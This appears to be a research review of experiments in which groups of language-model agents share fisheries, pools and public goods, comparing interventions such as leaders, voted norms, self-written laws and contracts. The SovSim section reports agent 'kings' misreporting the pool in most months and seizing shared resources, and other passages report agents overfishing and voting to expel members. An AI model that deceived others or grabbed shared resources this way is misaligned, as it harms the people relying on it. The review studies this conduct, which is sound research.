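Most of the 2026 evidence comes from small or inexpensive models. Willis and colleagues used low reasoning effort to control costs, and two of the three models in the energy experiment were small. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, all well behind the best models available when the paper appeared.

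The leading models in OpenSocialJax exhausted their apples, but they had to discover the rules for themselves. The strongest models of late 2026 remain untested in a fishery whose rules they know. Size and newness predicted the results in Rehm's lake unevenly, so it would be unwise to extrapolate to these models from smaller related ones.

### A lake the models may have read about

Newer models may also do better because the problem was in their training data. Piatti and colleagues published GovSim's code and prompts, and later papers such as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) adapted its measures. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that test material can enter training data through blog posts, teaching materials and paraphrases as well as exact copies. A recent model could have been trained on text stating that five fishers on a 100-ton lake should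 take 10 tons each.

A catch of 10 tons does not prove that a model learned the answer from the original study's results. Some of the models tested in that study found the same answer, and they could not have learned it from those results. The answer is also easy to calculate, since it is half of 100 divided by five.

An agent's explanation can reveal errors that its catch does not. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), an agent in the GovSim fishery describes the lake as a logistic growth model with a capacity of 100 and a growth rate of 1, and then takes 10 tons. But the lake's stock doubles up to a fixed ceiling, which is not logistic growth. With the agent's numbers, the standard logistic formula allows a sustainable catch of at most 25 tons a month, or 5 tons per agent. The agent had apparently recognised a textbook problem and named the wrong model, but it still chose the right catch for this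 lake.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) provides a clearer case of a fixed answer. It studied a game where players contribute to avert a possible catastrophe. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly an equal share of the target 99.7% of the time. It did so even when the chance of catastrophe was zero and contributing was a waste, so it earned only half of the best possible payoff. The model could have memorised a solution or could strongly prefer equal division. In either case, its choices would look wise when the risk was high, even though it hadn't responded to the risk.

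*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues more generally that models cooperate because they learned from text that describes cooperation favorably, and that this makes their cooperation fragile when someone defects in an unfamiliar way. Models can also learn the opposite from their training text, since economics textbooks explain at length why a selfish player should contribute nothing to a public good.

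Familiarity with the lake scenario clearly isn't enough to prevent overfishing. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out more than a year after GovSim and still overfished in every round. A model can also know the standard answer without acting on it, so prior exposure weakens a dilemma as a test less than it weakens an exam question. However, success in the classic lake scenario no longer shows by itself that a model worked out the limit from the rules.

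Changing the numbers in the test would help distinguish models that can apply the rule, which would pass both versions, from models that recite the old answer. Suppose the remaining fish grow by half each month instead of doubling. Five agents can then take at most 33 tons from a full lake of 100 tons, or about 6.7 each, if it is to refill. If they recite the old answer and take 10 tons each, they leave 50, which grow to 75. The next month they take 50 again and leave 25, which grow to 37.5. They empty the lake in the third month.

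## Which interventions help groups of language models conserve?

The same language model can exhaust a lake's fish in one experiment and preserve them in another, depending on what researchers add to the setup. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues tested the effects of the monthly discussion and of a sentence about what happens if everyone overfishes. Later studies gave the agents new ways of reasoning about the lake, as well as leaders, norms, laws and contracts.

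### Discussion

Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of the monthly conversation by removing it for the four models that had sustained a resource in more than 10% of their runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B. Without discussion, the agents overused the resource by 22% (the paper's introduction gives 21%). The figure appears to come from GovSim's unreliable over-usage measure, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

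The agents mostly used the conversations to bargain. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify each utterance, and it labelled 54% as negotiation, 45% as information and 1% as excuses or punishment. When one of the researchers labelled 100 utterances by hand, 72 of the labels matched GPT-4-turbo's. In most conversations the agents settled on a limit at or below what the resource could sustain. An agent that had taken a large catch usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a bigger share.

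Most of the models in GovSim emptied the lake before their first discussion, so the experiment shows only that discussion helps models that can already get through the first month.

### A sentence that states the limit

Piatti and colleagues hoped that universalization, or asking what would happen if everyone did the same, would make the danger of a large catch more obvious. They added the sentence "if everyone takes more than f(t), the shared resources will decrease next month" to each agent's memory, with f(t) replaced by a number for the current month. The paper defines f(t) as the limit for the whole group, which is 50 tons for a full lake. But the sentence is useful only if the number is one agent's share, 10 tons, because five fishers who each thought 50 tons was safe would empty the lake.

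With the sentence, groups survived four months longer on average, each agent harvested 29 more units, and efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. The harvest and efficiency figures express the same result, because 29 is 24% of the 120 units an agent can sustainably harvest in a year. The averages leave out Claude-3 Opus, which was too expensive to rerun, and two combinations that had already lasted all twelve months. When Curvo and colleagues repeated the test in the fishery, large models conserved the fish with or without the sentence, and smaller ones failed without it.

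Besides a moral idea, the sentence gives the agent the answer to a calculation, updated as the stock changes. The agent doesn't have to work out that half the stock can regrow, or divide that half by five. With a prompt containing only the question of what would happen if everyone took as much as they could, the agent would still have to do this arithmetic.

Silverio and colleagues confirmed that the sentence improves sustainability, but concluded that most of the improvement comes from the number in it. When they tried other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numerical guidance consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. This fits the earlier result for Llama-3-70B, which could calculate the limit when asked but did not follow it when fishing.

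Van Erven and colleagues tested universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction, as well as a "veil of ignorance", the device from political philosophy of choosing rules without knowing which position one will occupy. Older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones did better when the limit was only implied. Stating the limit should therefore make less difference as models get better at working it out.

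GovSim's software always gives agents the correct figure for a sustainable catch. In a real fishery that figure would be an estimate, and if it were too high, all the agents that trusted it would overfish.

### Dividing the lake without talking

Agents may not need to talk if they can all work out the same division of the catch. *Theory of Scene* studies how copies of one model can do this. In a common approach called Theory of Mind, each agent predicts what the others will do and chooses its best response. But copies of one model tend to make the same prediction and respond the same way. For example, each of five fishers might predict that the other four will take 5 tons each, leaving 30 tons of the 50-ton limit. If all five then ask for 30 tons, they request 150 tons in total and empty the lake.

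In the paper's alternative, each agent considers before acting whether the situation already gives each agent its own part of the work, and whether they should all work on the same target, divide it, or take turns at different stages. If whatever one agent takes is lost to the others, they should divide the resource into separate shares. In the lake, the obvious division is a fifth of the sustainable catch each, and five copies can reach that answer independently.

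In GovSim, this method raised the total gain to 400, compared with 207 for Theory of Mind with the same information. If these totals cover five agents over twelve months, the maximum sustainable harvest is 600. The method needed no extra training or messages.

The prompt gives the agents part of the solution by telling them to divide a resource of this kind. They still have to calculate the limit, but the instruction is a strong hint not to compete for the largest share. Nothing in the method stops an agent that understands the division from deciding to take more.

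### Telling agents that they like each other

Agents' expectations of one another also depend on how the prompt describes their relationships. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* added statements to the GovSim prompts about how favourably the agents in each pair regarded each other, how much they trusted each other's word, or how readily they went along with each other's proposals. Every agent could read all the statements, and the rules of the fishery stayed the same.

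The paper compared groups of three agents whose relationships were all positive with groups whose relationships were all negative, using four models and three kinds of statement. The positive groups did clearly better in 10 of the 12 comparisons on a score that combined survival, overuse and other GovSim measures. In the other two, both with Qwen-3-32B, the difference could have been due to chance.

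A designer would usually be choosing between positive statements and none, and the results of that comparison were mixed. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with positive statements as without any. Llama-3.3-70B improved substantially in several versions, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B improved in some and got worse in others. Even telling the agents that their relationships were neutral changed the results. The experiment's evidence that declared friendship protects a commons is weaker than its evidence that hostility harms one.

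Positive relationships can also make agents agree too easily. In the paper's experiments, when groups of models debated factual questions, entirely positive relationships usually made the final answers less accurate. A fishing group could likewise agree on a quota that is too high, although the paper includes no test of this.

### Elected leaders

Prompts can tell agents about the lake or about each other, but they don't give the group a way to choose a common plan. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to the GovSim fishery. Most of their runs had eight agents and lasted up to six cycles. After each harvest, the remaining fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the usual ceiling of 100 units. At the average factor of 2, each agent could safely take 6.25 units from a full lake.

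Four of the eight agents were candidates with assigned characters. Altruistic candidates put the group's reward above their own, and prosocial ones tried to maximise the group's reward. Individualistic candidates tried to maximise their own reward, and competitive ones also wanted the others to earn little. Before each harvest, every candidate wrote a policy, and the other four agents voted. All eight then privately chose their catches with the winning policy in their prompts, but they did not have to follow it. Only the elected leader saw everyone's true catch, and it wrote a report and opened the discussion.

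Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare groups with elected leaders, one permanent leader or no leader. Elected leaders raised the total harvest by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with no leader. Compared with permanent leaders, they raised the harvest by 16.7% and survival time by 35.5%. The table shows the results for eight copies of GPT-4o whose prompts encouraged honesty.

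| Leader | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Runs that lasted | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% | 0.79 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% | 0.97 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% | 0.90 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% | 0.76 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% | 0.78 |

The leader's character mattered more than whether the leader was elected. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups with elected leaders on every measure, and groups with a permanent competitive leader depleted the lake faster than groups with no leader. The 16.7% advantage of elected leaders over permanent ones depends on averaging all four characters equally, including the competitive one.

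Elections are useful when a group does not know in advance which leader to trust. The agents generally gave most of their votes to prosocial and altruistic candidates, and often gave none to competitive ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less consistent and sometimes supported individualistic candidates, particularly when the prompts allowed agents to deceive each other.

Leadership may not be the only reason groups with elections did better than leaderless ones. Half the agents in an election had assigned characters, some of which made them catch fewer fish. The timing of the policy probably mattered too. A group with a leader reads a common plan before its first harvest, while a leaderless group harvests before it can talk. With twenty copies of GPT-4.1 and honest prompts, every leaderless group emptied the lake in the first cycle, while 90% of the groups with elections lasted all six cycles. Giving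 a leaderless group a plan before the first harvest would show how much of the benefit comes from timing alone.

Leaders can also make a group too cautious. In the twenty-agent runs, each agent's equal share of the sustainable catch was 2.5 units. When most candidates were altruistic or prosocial, 80% of the groups lasted, but they harvested only 117 units on average, compared with 207 units when most candidates were individualistic or competitive and all the groups lasted.

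### Norms that agents vote on

A group can also choose its rules without a leader. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested this in a fishery where the agents did not know how their actions led to payoffs. Each agent chose how much effort to put into fishing, and the catch depended on the effort and the stock. Agents had to eat a fixed amount each round. A run ended as soon as the stock was too low or one agent starved, so a group could fail by fishing too little or too much.

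The agents could pay to punish each other and could learn in two ways. They saw what some of the others had done and earned, so they could imitate the most successful. Each round, every agent also proposed a norm in a short sentence, the group voted, and all the agents saw the winning norm before the next harvest. This process takes only two model calls per agent, far fewer than a long discussion.

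Gupta and colleagues removed imitation and voting, separately and together, for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. No run could last more than 50 rounds.

| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither imitation nor voting | 16.2 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |

The average over all versions, including the one with both imitation and voting, was 21.0 rounds. If each version had the same number of runs, groups with both lasted about 23 rounds, fewer than groups with voting alone. Imitation may have hurt because the fisher who earns most in the short run is often overfishing. Gupta and colleagues suggest this explanation for groups that started with selfish norms, which lasted 38.2 rounds with voting alone.

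Voting helped some models more than others. With voting alone, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B averaged 32.3. Agents that vote on a common rule still need to notice when it is wrong. In the full version, DeepSeek-R1 kept revising its norms. It quickly changed its target for fishing effort, then cautiously raised it after round 40, while GPT-4o left its target almost unchanged.

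The starting norms mattered less than the choice of model. In a fishery with fast regrowth, groups of smaller models often lasted longer when they started with selfish norms, because some altruistic groups caught too little and starved. Survival in this experiment therefore doesn't simply measure restraint.

### Laws that agents write themselves

The agents in Gupta's fishery could ignore the norm they had chosen, though they risked punishment. In Rehm's system, GovSim-SelfGovern, the software carries out the laws. The system adds a legislature to the fishery in which each of five agents needs seven units a round.

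After each harvest, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose one law as a short Python program. A law can set catch limits and penalties, remove an agent from the group, or move money between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, but it cannot create money. The software first runs each proposal on a copy of the fishery. If the proposal breaks a rule, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it. The agents then vote on a summary of the law and a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority takes effect and runs every round.

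Rehm tested eight models in three fisheries, with five runs per model in each. He counted a run as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, so a group could succeed after voting to remove some of its members. The table shows the largest sustainable catch once the lake had reached its final size. The five agents together needed 35 units.

| Fishery | Final sustainable catch | Success without laws | Success with laws |
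|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the ample fishery, laws raised the number of successful runs from 21 to 30 out of 40. Five of the eight models improved, and only Mistral Small 4 got worse. Rehm matched each run with laws to a run of the same model without them. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3 only the group without them did. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time (p = .035), but Rehm made six such comparisons, and the result was not significant after correcting for this (p = .211). The benefit is plausible, but 40 pairs are too few to establish it.

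The second fishery starts with a full lake of 100 units, but its capacity falls to 65. The lake can feed all five agents for the whole run if they save enough early. Laws did not raise the success rate, although groups with them lasted about a round longer.

### Why laws failed when fish were scarce

In the harshest fishery, the lake's capacity falls to 56 units, and the sustainable catch of 28 feeds exactly four of the five agents. The group can feed all five only by drawing on savings. Otherwise it has to remove a member or let one starve.

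The agents often proposed removing members but almost never approved it. Rehm classified the 2,171 laws that agents proposed in the three fisheries where they had no extra reasoning or other help.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the preview naming who would go | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal, with nobody named yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

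The agents had some reason to reject these laws. In the harshest fishery, 91 of the 118 removal proposals that named someone would have expelled at least two agents. A healthy lake could have fed four, so many of these proposals would have expelled more agents than necessary. Agents who would have been expelled voted yes 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed, 18%. Only one of the 91 passed. The agent that proposed it was among the four it removed, and that run was the only one in the harshest fishery to succeed without further help.

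Rehm tried three changes to see what would improve these results:

- **Extended reasoning** before proposals and decisions raised success from 2.5% to 27.5%. The agents proposed more removals and approved more of them.
- **A treasury with 100 units** also raised success to 27.5%. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.
- **A dictator** who could enact laws without a vote raised success to 15.0%, but this increase could have been chance.

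The treasury made the problem much easier. With a healthy lake, the group fell seven units short each round, and the treasury's 100 units could cover that for fourteen rounds, longer than the whole run. But the agents had to pass a law before spending the money, and they still had to keep the lake from collapsing. They failed in 29 of 40 runs, even though they had enough resources to save everyone.

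Most groups with a dictator still failed even though every removal the dictator proposed took effect, which suggests that the voting rule was not the only obstacle. Dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than groups that voted, and less than a third as many as groups with extended reasoning. This makes it hard to separate the effect of concentrated power from the effect of passing fewer laws.

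Removing a member early may work better than removing one late. All seven groups that first removed a member in rounds 0 to 2 succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. But the sample is small, and the groups that acted early may have been doing better anyway.

### Changing what voters see

Rehm then tested whether the way a law appears on the ballot affects the vote. He took a law from one of the runs and changed when it would remove an agent and how it was described in the preview.

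Delaying removal raised approval of the law more than anonymity did. When the law would remove a named agent immediately, 8.3% of voters approved. When it would act in a later round, 54.7% approved if the preview named nobody and 32.6% if it named the future victim. In a follow-up test, 15.0% approved immediate removal when only the number of agents was stated.

Two-thirds of the voters who saw the delayed law without a named victim mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most of them had noticed this consequence. Naming the victim reduced approval by 38.6 percentage points when the victim was the voter and by 5.5 points when it was someone else.

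Adding one sentence about motives to the prompt could also change the vote. In the harshest conditions, 34% of agents accepted their own removal without such a sentence. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 points when agents were told that removal required a documented violation, evidence and a warning, but by only 10 points when they were told that the removed agent would die.

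These tests used isolated ballots, so they don't show whether passing more removal laws would have saved the fishery. A delayed removal might also come too late. Raising approval by hiding the name of the agent to be removed doesn't necessarily improve the decision, since most proposals in the harshest fishery that named agents for removal would have expelled more of them than was necessary to keep the lake healthy.

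### Contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation

Tewolde and colleagues compared institutions for language models more systematically, but in games without a resource that regrows or runs out. They had six models play the prisoner's dilemma, the public-goods game and two similar games in every combination.

They tested four ways to make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and remember the last three rounds.
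- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round but can see what those partners did before.
- **Mediation:** players may let a third party choose for them under a published rule.
- **Contracts:** players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A mediator's rule can be simple. In one prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate their moves to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player has delegated, delegating too yields 2 points, while defecting yields only 1. If the other player has not delegated, delegating gives the same result as defecting. A selfish player therefore never scores lower by delegating than by choosing its own move.

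The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and then vote for one. The table gives the models' average payoffs, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column gives the results of Tewolde and colleagues' simulation of a population in which better-scoring models became more common.

| Institution | Average payoff | After selection for higher scores |
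|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners shown | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with only partners' own actions shown | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four institutions can support full cooperation among selfish players, although players can also keep defecting. The differences in the table therefore come from how well the models used each institution. With mediators, GPT-4o scored only 0.24, while Gemini 3 Flash scored above 0.85. With reputation, scores fell when the models were also given information about their partners' earlier partners, although in theory this should help players judge whether a past defection was justified. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

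Groups in GovSim fish the same lake repeatedly, but many emptied it before they could respond to each other's catches. In a repeated matrix game, players can continue after a bad round, so they have more time to learn to cooperate.

Mediators and contracts would both be new to the lake. A mediator could take 10 tons for each of the five agents if all of them delegated. Its threat to defect if someone refuses would be more dangerous there, because taking everything could end the fishing for good. Contracts would need a reliable record of each catch and a way to collect payments. They worked under such conditions for learning agents in the apple commons, but Tewolde and colleagues' results don't show whether language models would write good contracts for a stock that regrows.

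### Ranking the interventions

Telling models the current sustainable catch is the intervention with the strongest evidence. It helped many models in GovSim, and Silverio and colleagues confirmed the improvement. Their comparison with ethical prompts suggests why it works. It probably helps older and weaker models most.

Setting a common plan before the harvest ranks second. Faulkner and colleagues found a large effect in hundreds of simulations, but their evidence is stronger for having a leader who wants the group to do well than for holding elections. Discussion ranks third because Piatti and colleagues tested removing it only with models that already had some success at conserving, and the size of its effect is uncertain.

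The next interventions had large effects in single studies. Rehm's stocked treasury and extended reasoning both helped in a fishery that could not feed everyone. The treasury is weaker evidence about cooperation because it added resources, and extended reasoning had mixed results in the shared energy reserve. The method in *Theory of Scene* produced nearly twice the harvest of Theory of Mind, but its prompt encourages agents to divide the resource.

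The evidence for voting on norms is weaker because the benefit varied so much between models. The evidence for self-written laws is weaker still, since their benefit with ample fish was not statistically significant after correction and disappeared when fish were scarce. Of the interventions that researchers tested in a fishery, friendly relationships have the least support, because adding them to an ordinary prompt sometimes made the results worse.

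Contracts and mediators can't be placed in this ranking yet. They produced the most cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison, but a fair test would use a simulated lake that the agents can empty in the first month.

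## What makes a group that conserves collapse?

A group of agents that conserves a resource under one set of conditions can exhaust it under another. Scarcity can cause this, as it did in the shared energy reserve, and the laws that agents wrote for themselves hardly helped when fish were scarce. A group can also fail when the resource is as productive as before, if a greedy agent joins, one member has more power than the rest, or the group is too large. Researchers have tested all three with language models. Only the newcomer experiment disturbs a group partway through a run, while the others compare separate groups under different conditions.

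### A greedy newcomer

Four fishers who share the 100-ton lake can each take 12.5 tons a month. When a fifth joins, the equal share falls to 10 tons, so the original four have to cut their catches by 20% even if the newcomer takes no more than that share.

Suppose the four already take only 10 tons each, and the newcomer takes 40. The remaining 20 tons double to 40, and the next month's limit is 20 tons, or 4 each. If the four keep taking 10 tons each, they empty the lake even if the newcomer catches nothing. The group survives only if the newcomer stops overfishing and the others also cut back for a while. Recovery also depends on the newcomer's first catch leaving some fish, since it could have taken all 60 tons that the others left.

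Piatti and colleagues tested this in GovSim with GPT-4o. Four agents shared the resource for three months before a fifth joined, having seen none of those months. The newcomer's prompt described someone who wanted to make money, did not care whether any fish were left in future and was willing to break the rules. The researchers also added a line to the four original agents' prompts stating that they cared about their village and its people.

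| Scenario | Runs that survived, standard version | Runs that survived, with newcomer | Average months, standard version | Average months, with newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| River | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 9.2 | 3.4 |

Over the three scenarios, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, the average gain per agent from 66.0 to 34.8 units, and equality from 94.4% to 71.7%.

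In some runs, discussion persuaded the newcomer to cooperate. In one conversation, another agent asked the newcomer, Luke, to adjust after he caught 40 of the month's 80 tons. Luke admitted that his approach had been aggressive and offered to work out a sustainable plan. The locals could not fine or exclude him, and his prompt told him not to care, but he still yielded to polite objections. A newcomer that followed such a prompt strictly would be harder to restrain.

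Whether a group collapses also depends on how the other members respond to a careless one. In Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, four DeepSeek-V3 agents coped with one careless member, but four GPT-4-turbo agents did not.

The averages make the newcomer look more destructive than the evidence supports. The fall in the survival rate comes from three runs out of fifteen, which could easily be chance. At the river, some groups seem to have failed before the newcomer did anything. Runs there lasted 3.4 months on average, so at least one ended by the third month, before the newcomer's first harvest in the fourth. The published gains at the river have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 10.95, exactly what three runs with a gain of 20 and two with a gain of 0 would produce. Probably the software counted only what agents harvested after the newcomer arrived, and in two runs nothing was left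 by then. If so, the drop in gain from 66.0 to 34.8 partly reflects a shorter counting period.

The pasture runs are better evidence. All five lasted until the newcomer arrived, then collapsed that month or the next. But four of GPT-4o's five standard pasture runs also collapsed, so the newcomer probably hastened a failure that was already likely. In the fishery, which GPT-4o could manage, its groups survived the newcomer in every run.

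### One agent with more power

In a group of equals, the others can offset one agent's greed by taking less. This stops working if one agent moves last and is allowed to take everything the others leave. The others may also take more themselves if they expect that agent to take the rest.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* studies this with a simulation called SovSim. It adapts a 2011 laboratory experiment with people by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for twelve months. Each normally takes between $0 and $30 a month, in steps of $3. The remainder doubles, up to $120, so the group can take $60 from a full pool without shrinking it, or $15 each. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Each month an agent earns

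payoff = own extraction / 3 + remaining pool / 4

Here, money left in the pool pays everyone immediately, whereas fish left in the lake earn the agents nothing until somebody catches them. An agent who takes an extra $3 gains 1 point from the extraction and loses 0.75 from its share of the pool, for a net gain of 0.25, while the group as a whole loses 2. The group would earn the most by taking nothing until the end.

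SovSim has four games:

- **Equal power:** all four agents choose at the same time.
- **Boss:** three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then takes up to $30.
- **King:** the order is the same, but the king may take everything that remains.
- **King who can misreport:** before the other three choose, the king tells them how much the pool holds, and may lie.

A selfish king has good reason to hold back. Suppose the three peasants take $12 each, leaving $84. If the king takes it all, it earns 28 points and the game ends. If it takes $15, it earns 22.25 points and the pool refills, so doing the same every month would earn it 267 points over the year. Even if the peasants take their maximum the next month, a king that leaves $60 now earns 33 points over the two months, still more than 28. The king has the power to destroy the pool, but with peasants like these it would not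 profit from doing so before the final month.

The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve months.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
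| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Groups survived in 52 of 55 runs when all agents had equal power, and in 15 when a king replaced one of the equals. The paper's main comparison covers six of the eleven models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, o3, o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B), whose survival rate fell by an average of 76.7% with a king. Across all eleven models, the fall was 72.7%. GPT-5 went from surviving every run to surviving none.

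The boss game shows that a group can adapt to a greedy member whose catch has a limit. GPT-5's boss took about $30 a month, twice an equal share, but its workers made up for this by taking only about $9 each. Together they took about $57, just under the $60 limit, and the pool lasted all year. A king, however, can take more than the peasants can make up for.

Llama-3.3-70B's runs with a king show how quickly this happens. The published averages fit this sequence: the peasants took $15 each in the first month, the king took $60 of the remaining $75, and the last $15 doubled to $30. The peasants then took $9 each, which left $3, and the pool collapsed.

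### Was it the king's fault?

Across the eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the boss or king took a larger average share of what remained (correlation −0.86). Some of this is arithmetic, because a king who takes everything ends the run that month. The average can also understate the damage a king does. Llama's king took 80% of the remaining pool in the first month and nothing in the second, when little was left, so its average was only 40%.

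The correlation also leaves out the peasants. With a king in the group, GPT-5's peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in about 64% of their choices, and o4-mini's did so every time. GPT-5's peasants often reasoned that cooperating was pointless when the king could take everything. Leibo and colleagues call this motive fear, and it can empty the pool even if the king would have held back.

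It is harder to explain why so many kings depleted the resource they relied on. In separate tests, all six models in the main comparison usually recognised that sustained harvesting earns more over several months, scoring between 92% and 96%. GPT-4o-mini also chose a sustainable amount in every test question, but as king it took an average of $72.60 in the first month.

The prompt may have contributed. It gives the formula for an agent's payoff "this month" and sets no goal for the year, whereas GovSim's agents are told to think about long-run income. A king who maximises only the current month's payoff should take everything, and one of GPT-4o-mini's kings said it was taking $72 of the remaining $78 to maximise its payoff. But agents with equal power read the same formula, and nearly all held back. Testing a prompt with an explicit long-run goal would show how much of the greed comes from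 the wording.

The word "king" doesn't seem to explain these results. In the paper's tests with neutral names such as "Agent D" instead of titles, GPT-4o still conserved the pool in every run and GPT-4o-mini still destroyed it almost at once.

People in the original experiment played only once, so a human king could take a large amount without losing anything later. Human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o's kings took about the same in their first month, while Llama's took $60, even though they could lose income in the eleven months that followed.

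Kings who could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 months. Most announced less than the true amount, which encourages the peasants to take less and leaves more for the king. With misreporting, the average run for the six main models fell only from 4.5 to 3.8 months, a difference that could be chance, but payoffs clearly shifted towards the king.

SovSim leaves out most of what might restrain a ruler. The agents can't talk, punish the king or replace it. They also know which month is the last, so surviving twelve months doesn't mean a group would have lasted longer. Llama's equal-power groups earned exactly 920 points, which is what four agents get if they take $15 each for eleven months and then empty the pool. GPT-4o's king took about $15 a month until the last month, when it took about $75, explaining that the pool no longer needed to regrow.

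### Large groups

As in the lake, each user has less reason to hold back in a larger group. The common-pool game that Willis and colleagues used lets us calculate how much less.

If S is the stock, n the number of users and c the number who take half their share instead of all of it, the amount left after a harvest is

L = S × c / (2n)

and the next stock, up to the capacity K, is

L + 2L × (1 − L/K)

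A full stock regrows completely if everyone holds back and is permanently lost if nobody does. Between these extremes, the equation gives a stable stock only when more than two-thirds of the users hold back. With fewer, the stock shrinks towards zero.

A user gains much more by always taking a full share in a large group than in a small one. In a group of four, one such user reduces the stock to about 44% of capacity in the long run, but earns only about 15% more over the game's 20 rounds than by holding back, if the other three never react. In a group of 64, one such user leaves the stock above 98% of capacity and earns about 97% more. Capacity grows with the number of users, so the larger group has no less capacity per user.

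The group of 64 can have 21 greedy users before the stock starts to shrink to zero, while the group of four can have one. A large group can therefore look safe for a long time while more and more of its members gain a reason to take a full share.

Willis and colleagues took the programs that their three small models had written and ran them in groups of up to 256. When every program in a group had been written under an instruction to serve the group, those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini kept the total payoff high at every group size. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's programs did well in groups of four with any mixture of selfish and group-minded programs, but a group of 64 made up entirely of group-minded ones reached only half the possible payoff. An instruction to be altruistic therefore doesn't guarantee a high payoff, and a test in a small group can miss the problem.

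### When users copy success

Willis and colleagues' simulation of users who copy one another had 512 users, each with an AI assistant defined by one of the three models and either a selfish or a group-minded instruction. In each generation, every user played four games in randomly drawn groups and then compared its payoff with that of one other user. It copied that user's model and instruction with probability

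1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

The gap is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At β = 1, a user who earned 0.2 less switches 55% of the time. A user who switches gets a new program written by that model under that instruction, because users can see each other's results but not the code. A model or instruction also occasionally changes at random.

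After 2,000 generations of the common-pool game, 81% of users in the groups of 64 had selfish instructions. Those groups kept only 15% of the possible payoff, compared with 91% in groups of four.

Within any one group, a user who takes a full share always earns more than one who takes half. Restraint can spread only if restrained users end up in groups that earn more, and with small groups this often happens by chance. If half of all users hold back and groups form at random, 31% of groups of four contain at least three restrained users, enough to keep the stock alive. Those groups earn far more than the others, and users elsewhere copy their members. Only about 0.4% of groups of 64 contain the 43 restrained users they need. Nearly every large group has close to the average mixture, so earnings differ mainly between greedy and restrained users of the same stock, and users copy the greedy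 ones because they earn more.

Willis and colleagues suggest that this process, known as group selection, is the likely reason for the difference, but their additional runs show that it can't be the whole explanation. The table gives the results for the common-pool game when users follow payoffs more weakly or more strongly.

| β | Payoff achieved, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded instructions, groups of 4 | Payoff achieved, groups of 64 |
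|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83% | 61% | 24% |
| 1 | 91% | 56% | 15% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 8% |

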